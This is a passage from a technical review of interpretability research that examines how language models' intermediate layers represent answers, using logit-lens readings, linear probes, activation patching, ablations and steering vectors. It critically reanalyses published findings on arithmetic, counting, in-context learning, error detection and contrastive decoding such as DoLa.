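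The apparent delay of up to 12 layers between computing a sum and making it readable may partly reflect a difference in difficulty between the two tests. The probe's task had only ten possible sums, whereas the lens test required the correct token to rank above about 128,000 others. Using the lens to rank only the tokens from "500" to "509" would be a fairer comparison.

The probe's task was also narrow because only the last digit varies within 500 to 509, so a probe can succeed without recovering the rest of the sum. When Yan trained probes to read each digit of three-digit sums, their accuracy levelled off only after about layer 28, close to where the lens usually finds the answer. Part of the delay therefore depends on the choice of probe.

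In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers and examined the last-layer state before each digit of the sum. From a single vector, their probes could recover the correct digit, the digit the model was about to write, and the carry from the columns to the right. When the model is wrong, the correct digit can therefore be present in the last-layer state even though the output matrix ranks another digit above it and no later layer remains to use it.

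They explain many of these errors as carries that the model rounds wrongly. If $r_{p+j}$ is the sum of the digits in the column $j$ places to the right of position $p$, they define the carry potential as

$$\Phi_p = \sum_{j\ge 1} \frac{r_{p+j}}{10^j}$$

and the true carry is $\Phi_p$ rounded down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the units add up to 11 and the tens to 14. The potential at the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, so the carry is 1. Wen and colleagues propose that the model has a noisy estimate of this potential. If the true value is 0.98 and the estimate is 1.03, the model carries 1 instead of 0 and writes a digit that is one too high.

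The plots fit this account, since wrong runs tend to lie between the clusters for neighbouring digits. The claim that the correct digit is present may then mean only that the state contains the column sum and an estimate of the carry, from which a trained probe can decode the digit more reliably than the model does.

### A probe that does the arithmetic

Multi-step expressions allow a similar comparison for intermediate results. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.2 3B on expressions such as "2 + 3 * 3 =", again without demonstrations. A model that works in steps should compute 9 before 11. The analysis covers only the 4,401 of 8,547 expressions that the model evaluated correctly.

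The lens ranked the intermediate result first at some layer in 63.6% of these runs, always between layers 16 and 27 and always after an MLP block. After layer 0, a linear probe could already predict the intermediate result well.

It is unlikely that the model had finished the multiplication at layer 0. A probe can do well if the state contains the two numbers to be multiplied, because a linear formula approximates their product. For numbers $a$ and $b$ drawn evenly from 1 to 9, the mean is 5 and the variance is 20/3. The best linear guess for $ab$ is $5a + 5b - 25$, and the share of the variance in the product that it explains is

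$$R^2 = \frac{2\cdot 5^2\cdot \frac{20}{3}}{2\cdot 5^2\cdot \frac{20}{3} + \left(\frac{20}{3}\right)^2} \approx 0.88$$

For addition, the corresponding figure is 1, since a sum is linear in its parts. We would therefore see a high $R^2$ at an early layer even if the model had only encoded the numbers. To show that the model has multiplied them, a probe has to beat this formula by a clear margin.

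The lens result needs a baseline too, because many small numbers, including the intermediate result, may rise in the ranking when the next token will be a number. We could measure this baseline by counting how often the lens ranks an equally small but irrelevant number first. In the 36.4% of runs where the intermediate result never ranked first, the model may have used another method, or it may have computed the result but stored it in a direction that the lens can't read.

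Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues then zeroed the attention output of one layer at a time. Without attention in layer 0, the model got 95.7% of the answers wrong, and without attention in layer 1 it got 42.2% wrong. Zeroing attention after layer 19 had little effect. The early layers are necessary, but this doesn't show that they compute the intermediate result, because zeroing also gives every later layer an unusual input.

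A more specific intervention swapped parts of the vectors at the "+" and "*" signs. In "3 + 4 * 5 =", the swap was meant to change the answer from 23 to 35, the result of working from left to right. The swap worked in several examples. However, the procedure selected the parts that most raised the wrong answer's logit, so the result shows that these parts can change the order of operations, but not that the model normally stores the order there.

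### A count that points the wrong way

Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, describes a failure in which the model seems to represent the correct answer but does not output it. The task is to say how many cats a passage mentions, with no solved examples. In Qwen3-8B, linear probes recovered the count with an $R^2$ of up to 0.997, but when choosing among the digits 1 to 9, the model was right 13.7% of the time, barely better than guessing.

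The proposed cause is a mismatch between the probe's direction and the digits' unembedding vectors. The probe estimates the count from the state $h$ as $\hat c = w\cdot h + b$, where $w$ is its direction. Ignoring normalisation, the logit of digit $k$ is $e_k\cdot h$, where $e_k$ is that digit's unembedding vector. If $w$ and $e_k$ are perpendicular, moving the state along $w$ changes the probe's count but not the digit's logit.

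The cosine between two vectors is 0 when they are perpendicular and 1 when they point the same way. Garcia found an average absolute cosine of 0.016 between the count directions and the number tokens, compared with 0.013 for random directions. Almost any two directions in a 4,096-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so these values alone are not surprising. A probe for the token the model predicted next gave a cosine of 0.115, which shows that directions the model uses for output can be better aligned.

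Regression weights can also differ from the direction in which the states move as the count grows. Garcia therefore tried other definitions, including the difference between average states, which gave a cosine of 0.038, about three times the random value but still small.

The first of two repairs retrained only the nine rows of the output matrix that belong to the digits. The second adjusted the attention layers using LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to existing weights.

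| Qwen3-8B, counting | Best among nine digits | Best in whole vocabulary | Free generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 13.7% | 0.0% | 7.2% |
| Nine output rows retrained | 60.7% | 60.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention adjusted with LoRA | 96.0% | 91.7% | 83.1% |

The 60.3% comes from a separate version of the nine rows, which was also trained to give the correct digit a higher logit than the strongest non-digit token. The version trained only to choose among digits never produced the right answer in free generation, because non-digit tokens still had higher logits.

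Garcia concludes that the model represents the count but cannot output it. The first repair, which retrains nine output rows, is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because those rows are a linear probe on the last state. Its success confirms that the last state contains some information about the count, which the original probes had already suggested. The LoRA repair trains 7.67 million new parameters on counting, so it may improve the model's counting as well as its ability to output the count.

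The probes also did suspiciously well at layer 0, with an $R^2$ of 0.977. Their input there was the average of the states at every mention of the animal. As a control, Garcia trained probes on shuffled counts, which gave an $R^2$ of −0.042. This rules out mere memorisation of the training data. But the probes may still have inferred the count from simple clues, such as how much of the preceding text repeats the same word.

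The reported ranks are harder to interpret. In one analysis, the correct digit's median rank at the last layer was about 55,000 before the LoRA repair and 1 after it. In another, the unmodified model ranked the correct digit 9th when the count was 1 and 70th when it was 7. The lens reproduces the model's output at the last layer, so the two analyses can't have processed the same prompts in the same way.

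### Steering without a readable answer

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) compares the lens with function vectors, which make a model perform a task without demonstrations in the prompt. In most cases where the two disagreed, steering with the vectors worked but the lens did not show the answer. Nadaf had expected the lens to show answers that steering failed to produce.

To build a vector for a task, Nadaf ran 15 queries with five demonstrations each, then the same queries without demonstrations, and subtracted the average states at the last position:

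$$v_\ell = \bar h_\ell^{\text{with demonstrations}} - \bar h_\ell^{\text{without}}$$

Adding $\alpha v_\ell$ to the last position of a new prompt without demonstrations then steers the model. Nadaf tried several strengths $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 5 at different layers and kept the best result. For capitals in Llama-3.1-8B, steering at layer 4 gave 88% accuracy with the best of eight wordings and 66.5% on average over all eight. Accuracy was 8% without the vector and 84% with five demonstrations in the prompt.

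The lens, however, placed the correct capital among its top ten tokens only 5.6% of the time, even at its best layer. Across 12 tasks and six models, steering worked but lens accuracy stayed below 10% in 10 of 72 combinations, and the reverse occurred in only three. Nadaf concludes that function vectors steer models through directions that the unembedding cannot decode.

Comparing 0.88 with 0.056 is a problem because they come from different runs. The lens decoded the states of prompts without demonstrations and without the vector. The model rarely answers these prompts correctly, so we should expect low lens accuracy. It correctly reflects that the unsteered model was not going to give the capital.

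Nadaf also applied the lens to the vector itself. The top tokens were mostly fragments such as "deo" and "aber", even for vectors that steered with over 90% accuracy. This fits the idea that the vector encodes an operation. In the capitals task, it could hardly encode the answer, because the same vector has to work for every country.

With steering, Llama's accuracy on capitals was 88%, but the correct token was in the lens's top ten at most 7.8% of the time, at any later layer and with any wording. These figures are incompatible if both measure the next token, because an answer that the model gives next must rank first at the last layer.

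The likeliest explanation is the scoring. Nadaf counted an output as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in the first five generated tokens, while the lens looked for the answer only in the next position. If the model wrote a quotation mark and then "Lima", the output would count as correct but the lens reading might not. The unsteered runs show signs of the same problem:

| Task and model | Output correct, no vector | In the lens's top ten, no vector | Output correct, best vector |
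|---|---|---|---|
| Capital, Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 5.6% | 88% |
| First letter of a word, Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | 27% | 4.7% | 96% |
| First letter of a word, Gemma-2 9B Instruct | 41% | 8.1% | 100% |

Without steering, Gemma's output counts as correct in 41% of the first-letter runs, but the tracked letter reaches the lens's top ten in only 8.1%, so in most of the runs that counted as correct, the tracked token can't have been the model's next token.

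On Mistral 7B Instruct, steering raised the lens accuracy for object colours from about 1% to 92%. Nadaf suggests that vectors in Mistral write the answer into readable directions, while those in Llama and Gemma redirect later processing. This may be right, but the difference could also come from how the three model families split text into tokens. We would need to check which token each steered model produces first before accepting that there are two mechanisms.

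### Does the tuned lens settle it?

To test whether the plain lens was at fault, Nadaf also used a simplified tuned lens. Thirteen of 14 gaps remained, including the one for capitals, where accuracy stayed at 5.6%. (The main analysis counts only ten gaps, and Nadaf doesn't explain the difference.)

The usual tuned lens multiplies the state by a full matrix. The simplified one computes

$$T_\ell(h) = (1+\delta_\ell)\odot h + b_\ell$$

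where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. It can rescale each number in the state and add a constant, but it can't move information from one number to another. In the earlier example of positive and negative reviews, the first of two numbers separates the classes, but the unembedding reads only the second. No rescaling can make the second number differ between the classes, whereas a full matrix could copy the first number into it.

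A weak decoder can fail for more reasons than a strong one, so this restriction makes the failure weaker evidence that the answer is absent, not stronger evidence as Nadaf argues. The correction also slightly lowered accuracy in five of the six models, so the remaining gaps are weak evidence of what a full tuned lens would show.

A further test used a probe with 1,024 hidden units, which can combine numbers in more complicated ways, and evaluated it on inputs it had not seen in training. Nadaf paired it with a control task, in which an identical probe is trained on shuffled answers. The gap between the two scores, called selectivity, measures how much the probe gains from the real link between inputs and answers.

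The new probe closed five of the ten gaps. For capitals in Llama, applying it to the layer 2 state put the right token in the top ten 39.6% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the control. The early state therefore contained enough information about a country to narrow down its capital, although the plain lens showed almost nothing.

Nadaf describes the other five cases as invisible to every decoder. In three of them, which involve the colours of objects, the probe had the right colour in its top ten more than 80% of the time. The control did at least as well, because a top ten can include all of the roughly eight colours. Nadaf rightly doesn't count this as a success, but with both scores near the maximum, the test can't show that the colour is absent either.

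The probe also missed answers that the plain lens found. In Gemma-2 9B, the right capital was in the lens's top ten 93% of the time but never in the probe's. Countries rarely share a capital, so most of the capitals the probe was tested on had never been correct answers in its training data. The lens has an advantage over a probe trained on fewer than a hundred countries because the unembedding already covers every token.

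### Inferring an answer and naming it

Patching can show more than that the model uses the patched activations if the predicted answer is one that neither original run would give. Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, designed such a test for classification with demonstrations. They hypothesised that the model first infers the answer in a form that doesn't depend on the labels, then converts it into whatever label the demonstrations use.

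One task is to judge whether a second sentence follows from a first. In one prompt the demonstrations label the two classes "true" and "false", and in another they label the same classes "cat" and "dog". Suppose the model answers "true" to the first prompt and "dog" to the second. We then patch the last position's state after layer $\ell$ from the first run into the second.

If the inserted state doesn't yet contain an answer, the later layers can still work from the second prompt, and the output should stay "dog". If the state already contains the label word, the output should be "true". If it contains the answer but not the label word, the model should combine the first prompt's answer with the second prompt's labels and output "cat".

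In Gemma-7B, which has 28 layers, "cat" was most frequent after insertions at around layers 18 to 20. Tao and colleagues found the same sequence in models of up to 70 billion parameters, and in sentiment and topic classification. The layers varied between models but were similar across tasks within each model.

This is good evidence that the state contains an answer and that later layers use it. The two prompts have different test sentences, so the model can't produce "cat" by solving the second prompt alone. A constant preference for one word can't explain the result, as long as the output still follows the first prompt's answer when the two prompts swap roles. The peak doesn't mark exact boundaries, though, because some of the layers before or after it may do nothing for the task. Tao and colleagues focused on settings with accuracy above 70%, so the result mainly describes models that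 succeed.

A failed run could also be misread if the model solves the task but then chooses the wrong label. At layer 18, the model may have solved the task while "cat", the correct label, still ranks low under the lens. If it then chooses the wrong label, the profile of "cat" would look as if the model had never found the answer. Inserting the state from the failed run into a prompt with other labels could show whether it had. If the model then outputs the right answer in the new labels, it had found the answer in the failed run and failed only at naming it.

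Researchers also mask the demonstrations, blocking attention to them from a chosen layer onwards while leaving attention to the query intact. If accuracy stays the same, the later layers don't need to attend to the demonstrations, because the query positions already hold whatever the model took from them. That information could be the finished answer or only a representation of the task. Masking therefore gives an upper limit on the layer at which the model stops using the demonstrations, but doesn't show when the answer forms.

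### When an ablation changes nothing

If removing a component has no effect, the model may still have been using it. Suppose head A adds 3 to the logit of "Lima", and a later head B adds 3 only when "Lima" does not yet have the highest logit. With both heads intact, A raises "Lima" to the highest logit, so B adds nothing. If we remove A, B adds the 3 instead, and the final logit is unchanged.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) takes its name from the finding that when one attention layer is removed from a language model, another layer partly compensates for the loss. The paper also reports that late MLP blocks tend to lower the logit of the leading token. A small drop in the correct answer's logit in late layers may therefore be ordinary regulation of the model's confidence, and the drop may shrink when an earlier component no longer supports the answer.

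Compensation may also explain why zeroing heads did not remove the fixation that Liu found in Pythia-1B. The final normalisation can have a similar effect even if no other head changes its output. When we remove a large component, the vector becomes shorter, and the normalisation scales up the rest.

An effect can also be real but too small to change the answer. Mohsenvand (2026) shows in *Sketchpad* that if the correct token leads every other token by more than $2\tau$ logits, no change of at most $\tau$ in each logit can alter the top token. *Sketchpad* is a small model with an adapter that performs arithmetic one digit at a time. Its smallest lead over all 2,446 possible steps is 3.02 logits, so any intervention that moves each logit by less than 1.51 would leave every answer the same.

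Measuring the logit difference is therefore better than counting changed answers, which would miss many effects in confident models. To detect compensation too, researchers can hold the later components at their outputs from the normal run. In the example with two heads, removing A while holding B at zero lowers the logit of "Lima" by 3. Removing A while B can respond leaves the logit unchanged, because B makes up for the whole loss.

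## Predicting errors from the layer-wise profile

Comparing right and wrong runs requires knowing the correct answers. Someone who asks a model for the capital of Peru because they don't know it can't look up the rank of "Lima" at each layer. They can only follow the token the model outputs, or that token and other high-ranking candidates, without knowing which one is correct.

This makes a profile harder to interpret, because the model's top token finishes at rank 1 even when it is wrong. "Nairobi" rises late when it wrongly overtakes "Lima", but the correct 7 in off-by-one addition also rises late. *TRACE* (2026), a method for reducing false answers, scores every candidate answer at each layer by the average log-probability of its tokens. The scores show when one candidate overtakes another, but not whether the change was a mistake. Rana's forbidden-word experiment is unusual because the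 instruction names the wrong answer.

Detectors therefore have to learn from past answers. Researchers mark a set of answers right or wrong, train a classifier to predict the mark from the model's internal states, and test it on new questions. They usually report the AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

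### Following the model's own answer

Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, built a detector of this kind from four measures, taken at every layer:

- the entropy of the lens's distribution, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens
- the rank of the token that the model outputs
- the negative log-probability of that token
- whether that token belongs to the smallest set of top tokens that together hold 50%, 90%, 95% or 99% of the probability

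A random forest, which combines many decision trees, then predicted whether the answer was right. The experiments covered six chat models with 3 to 13 billion parameters on TriviaQA (trivia questions) and MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions). Both test factual knowledge, not learning a rule from demonstrations.

The table gives the results for TriviaQA. The first baseline always predicts the more common outcome, and the second uses the model's stated confidence in the answer it has just given.

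| Model | Accuracy, more common outcome | Accuracy, asking the model | Accuracy, plain lens | AUROC, asking the model | AUROC, plain lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 69.9% | 78.9% | 78.2% | 0.783 | 0.790 |
| Llama-2 13B | 59.1% | 59.9% | 77.9% | 0.512 | 0.847 |
| Llama-2 7B | 62.1% | 63.4% | 77.6% | 0.537 | 0.835 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 73.5% | 76.2% | 77.4% | 0.592 | 0.747 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.7% | 75.1% | 0.736 | 0.826 |
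| Qwen2.5-3B | 56.5% | 65.2% | 72.9% | 0.687 | 0.812 |

The detector is right about three quarters of the time for every model, but its advantage over the baselines varies. For Gemma it beats a constant guess by only four points, and for Llama-3 8B asking the model works as well. The gains are much larger for the two Llama-2 models. On MMLU, asking the models was nearly useless, while the lens had an AUROC between 0.711 and 0.939.

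The tuned lens did no better than the plain one. This is less surprising for a detector than it would be for a profile of the correct answer, because the classifier can learn a different threshold if the plain lens overestimates a token's log-probability by the same amount in every run.

It is less clear how much the earlier layers contribute. The most useful measures were the entropy and log-probability at the last layer, which don't require a lens. But in all six models, a classifier that used only the other layers had a higher AUROC than one that used only the last layer. Some early layers alone were also nearly as predictive as later ones. An early layer may indicate little more than how obscure the question's subject is, so a good control is a classifier that uses only the prompt's words or length. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), which predicts success from a model's states before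 it starts to answer, includes both controls.

### A score that needs the correct token

Rathi (2026), in *LayerLens*, a master's project at the University at Buffalo, summarises the shape of a rank profile in three numbers. Monotonicity $M$ is the share of steps between layers at which the rank improves. Entry speed $E$ is $(L - \ell_{100})/L$, where $\ell_{100}$ is the layer at which the token enters the top 100. Persistence $P$ is the share of layers at which the token is in the top ten. The uncertainty score is

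$$U = 1 - (\alpha M + \beta E + \gamma P)$$

with weights fitted to known outcomes. Persistence received most of the weight (0.861). On 32,453 tokens of ordinary text, without demonstrations, the score had an AUROC of 0.815, compared with 0.778 for the final softmax probability. Rathi presents this as a better way to estimate a model's uncertainty.

The comparison is unfair to softmax because the score uses the rank of the correct next token, which a user would not know. At the last layer, the correct token ranks first exactly when the model's prediction matches the text, so under exact matching that rank alone would give an AUROC of 1. Averaging it with the ranks from earlier layers removes most of this advantage. Even with access to the answer, the score did worse than softmax where the softmax probability was between 0.4 and 0.6 (0.601 against 0.837).

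Rathi found that predictions were wrong 86.1% of the time for tokens whose rank number drops only in the last quarter of the layers. A dropping rank number means that the correct token is moving up, so this class mostly resembles an answer that rises too late, not one that ranks first and is then overtaken.

The 86.1% figure comes from a soft scoring rule that accepts some predictions other than the exact next token. A prediction counts as right if WordNet, a dictionary database, lists it as a synonym of the true word. If WordNet does not cover the token, the prediction counts as right if its input embedding has a cosine similarity above 0.1883 with the true token's. Rathi found that opposites had more similar embeddings than synonyms, so this second step may accept "cold" for "hot".

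To judge the 86.1% error rate for late risers, we need the rate for all tokens under the same scoring, which Rathi does not report. We can estimate it roughly from how often the correct token ranked first at any layer. This was 47.4% for tokens that rose early, 27.8% for late risers and 41.5% for the rest, or 40% overall. Under exact matching, at least 60% of all predictions were therefore wrong at the last layer. Late risers do seem worse than average, but their error rate is less remarkable when most predictions are wrong anyway.

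The same figures suggest that the class includes some collapses. The correct token ranked first at some layer for 27.8% of late risers, but at most 13.9% of late risers ended with the right prediction. So in at least half of the cases where the correct token reached first place, it did not stay there.

These tokens had an average final softmax probability of 0.035, compared with 0.166 for tokens that rose early. The two groups therefore differ in softmax probability on average, contrary to Rathi's further claim that softmax cannot detect these tokens.

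### Contrasting layers to change the answer

Some methods try to correct errors rather than flag them. They do this during decoding, the step that turns the model's distribution into text. In *DoLa*, Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known of these methods that uses the lens. They assumed that a model adds factual knowledge mainly in its later layers, so a token whose probability is still growing there is more likely to be true.

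Let $q_N$ be the final distribution and $q_j$ the lens's distribution at an earlier layer $j$. For each new token, DoLa picks the layer $M$ whose distribution differs most from the final one. It measures the difference by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and at most $\log 2$. It then scores each token by

$$F(x) = \begin{cases} \log \dfrac{q_N(x)}{q_M(x)} & \text{if } q_N(x) \ge \alpha \max_w q_N(w) \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

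and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The condition, with $\alpha = 0.1$, removes tokens that are improbable at the last layer. Without it, a nonsense token that grew from one in a billion to one in a million would get a huge score.

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Washington State. At the early layer, "Seattle" has a probability of 0.5 and "Olympia" 0.05. At the last layer, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.4. The ratios of last-layer to early-layer probability are 1 and 8, so DoLa answers "Olympia", although "Seattle" is still the most probable token.

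DoLa can help only if the right answer is growing faster than competing tokens. In the worked example of late-layer collapse, contrasting the last layer with layer 20 would cut the correct token's final probability from 0.12 to about 0.02. Stopping at an earlier layer, which helped GPT-J under false demonstrations, would restore that token but give the wrong answer in the "Olympia" example. We would need to know which kind of failure had occurred to choose between the two corrections.

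Chuang and colleagues reported large gains for the original LLaMA models. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the 7-billion-parameter model chose the true answer 32.2% of the time with DoLa, up from 25.6% without it. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) later tested DoLa on ten models from seven families. With the best settings for each model, accuracy rose from 26% to 32% in the same LLaMA model and from 23% to 26% in Pythia-6.9B. In the other eight models it stayed the same or fell, by as much as five points in Qwen2 72B. They also found that the original evaluation had summed the scores $F$ without applying the softmax, which can favour answers because of their length. Correcting this reduced the share of probability LLaMA gave to true answers, a second measure, from 0.64 to 0.52, still above the 0.41 without DoLa.

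These tests put six solved questions in the prompt. The examples show how to answer, but they don't define a new rule, so the errors are not failures of in-context generalisation.

Da Silva and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to the profiles. In the models they examined, the probabilities of the right and wrong answers both stayed low until the same layer, and then rose together. If $q_M$ is equal for two tokens, dividing by it can't change which of them ranks higher. *PruneCD* (2025) reports an extreme case in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the early distributions that DoLa used had an average entropy of 11.75, compared with 1.37 at the last layer. Assuming natural logarithms, a uniform distribution over the model's roughly 128,000 tokens has an entropy of 11.76, so DoLa was dividing by almost the same number for every token.

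Researchers have since looked for a better contrast. *PruneCD* removes selected layers from the model instead of stopping at an early layer, and *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) uses attention to choose the early layer. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, describes a variant that extrapolates the probabilities past the last layer. All of these methods still need a rule for choosing which changes across layers to amplify.

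### Newer detectors and confident errors

The contrast that DoLa uses is more reliable for detecting errors than for correcting them. In *TriLens*, Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on the divergence between each layer and the last, and reached an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.89 on four question-answering datasets. Their own detector reached 0.89 to 0.94 using only three entropies per layer, computed by applying the lens separately to the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Adding the divergences to this detector made almost no difference.

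The TriLens detector also transferred between datasets, with an average AUROC of 0.848 when trained on one and tested on another. But some of these datasets supply both right and wrong answers, which the model only reads. High entropy may then reflect a mismatch between the supplied answer and what the model would have written, rather than indicate that the model is about to make a mistake.

In *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, Liu, Tang and Tung (2026) tested a correctness detector on answers that Qwen3.5-9B wrote. One of the detector's inputs is how much each attention and MLP block raises the logit of the output token. They trained it on questions that need several facts and tested it on three sets of simpler questions, where it had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.92 without supporting text. The hidden state from a single layer did nearly as well, at 0.80 to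 0.92, so the rest of the profile added little. Classifiers given only the text scored within a few points of the detector on familiar datasets but did much worse on some of the new ones. This suggests that some of the signal is in the wording of the questions and answers, but that part transfers badly.

Confident errors are harder to detect. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) counted wrong answers to which a model gave a probability of at least 0.95. On 22,267 factual questions, the base version of Mistral-7B made 97 such errors and the instruction-tuned version made 1,366. Under the plain lens, the top token usually settled only in the last 15% of the layers for both confident errors and equally confident right answers, and the two groups' average curves overlapped at intermediate depths. They conclude that there is no early warning. A trained classifier could still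 find a difference despite the overlapping averages, but the overlap suggests that much of what other detectors measure is ordinary uncertainty. DoLa and four other corrections applied while the model answered removed at most about 8% of the confident errors.

None of these detectors separates failed in-context generalisation from other errors. Some tests include a passage containing the answer, but none requires the model to infer a rule from demonstrations.

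### One signal, several causes

A detector needs only a measurement that tends to differ between right and wrong answers, whatever causes the difference. *Belief-Trajectory Energy* (Ying, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single measurement can have many causes. The paper computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the lens's distributions at each pair of neighbouring layers and averages it over the tokens of a text. The result is large when the model's prediction changes a lot from one layer to the next.

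When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct read correct solutions to problems, these changes in the middle layers increased with the difficulty of the problem, with a rank correlation between 0.33 and 0.66 on four benchmarks. But in three of the five models Ying and colleagues tried, the middle layers changed less on a set of competition problems than on much easier school problems. They suspect that these models had seen more competition mathematics in training. Disrupting the text of a solution, while leaving the problem unchanged, reduced the changes in the middle layers and increased them in the last few. The full profile also distinguished peer reviews written by people from those written by language models almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.998.

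A large change near the end could therefore come from a hard problem or a damaged text, and its size can also depend on the model's training data. If such a measurement predicts errors, it may do so only because models make more errors on hard or unfamiliar questions. The label "wrong" covers all four failure profiles, so training a classifier on that label does not teach it to distinguish them.

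On in-context tasks, a detector trained on correctness would learn to accept runs in which a shortcut happens to give the right answer, as one does in some of Gemma-2 9B's base-8 sums.

Researchers could test whether a detector responds to failed generalisation by keeping the query fixed and changing only the demonstrations. A detector that had learned only which queries are hard would give every version of the prompt a similar score. Researchers would also have to label each run by the rule the model followed, as well as by its answer.
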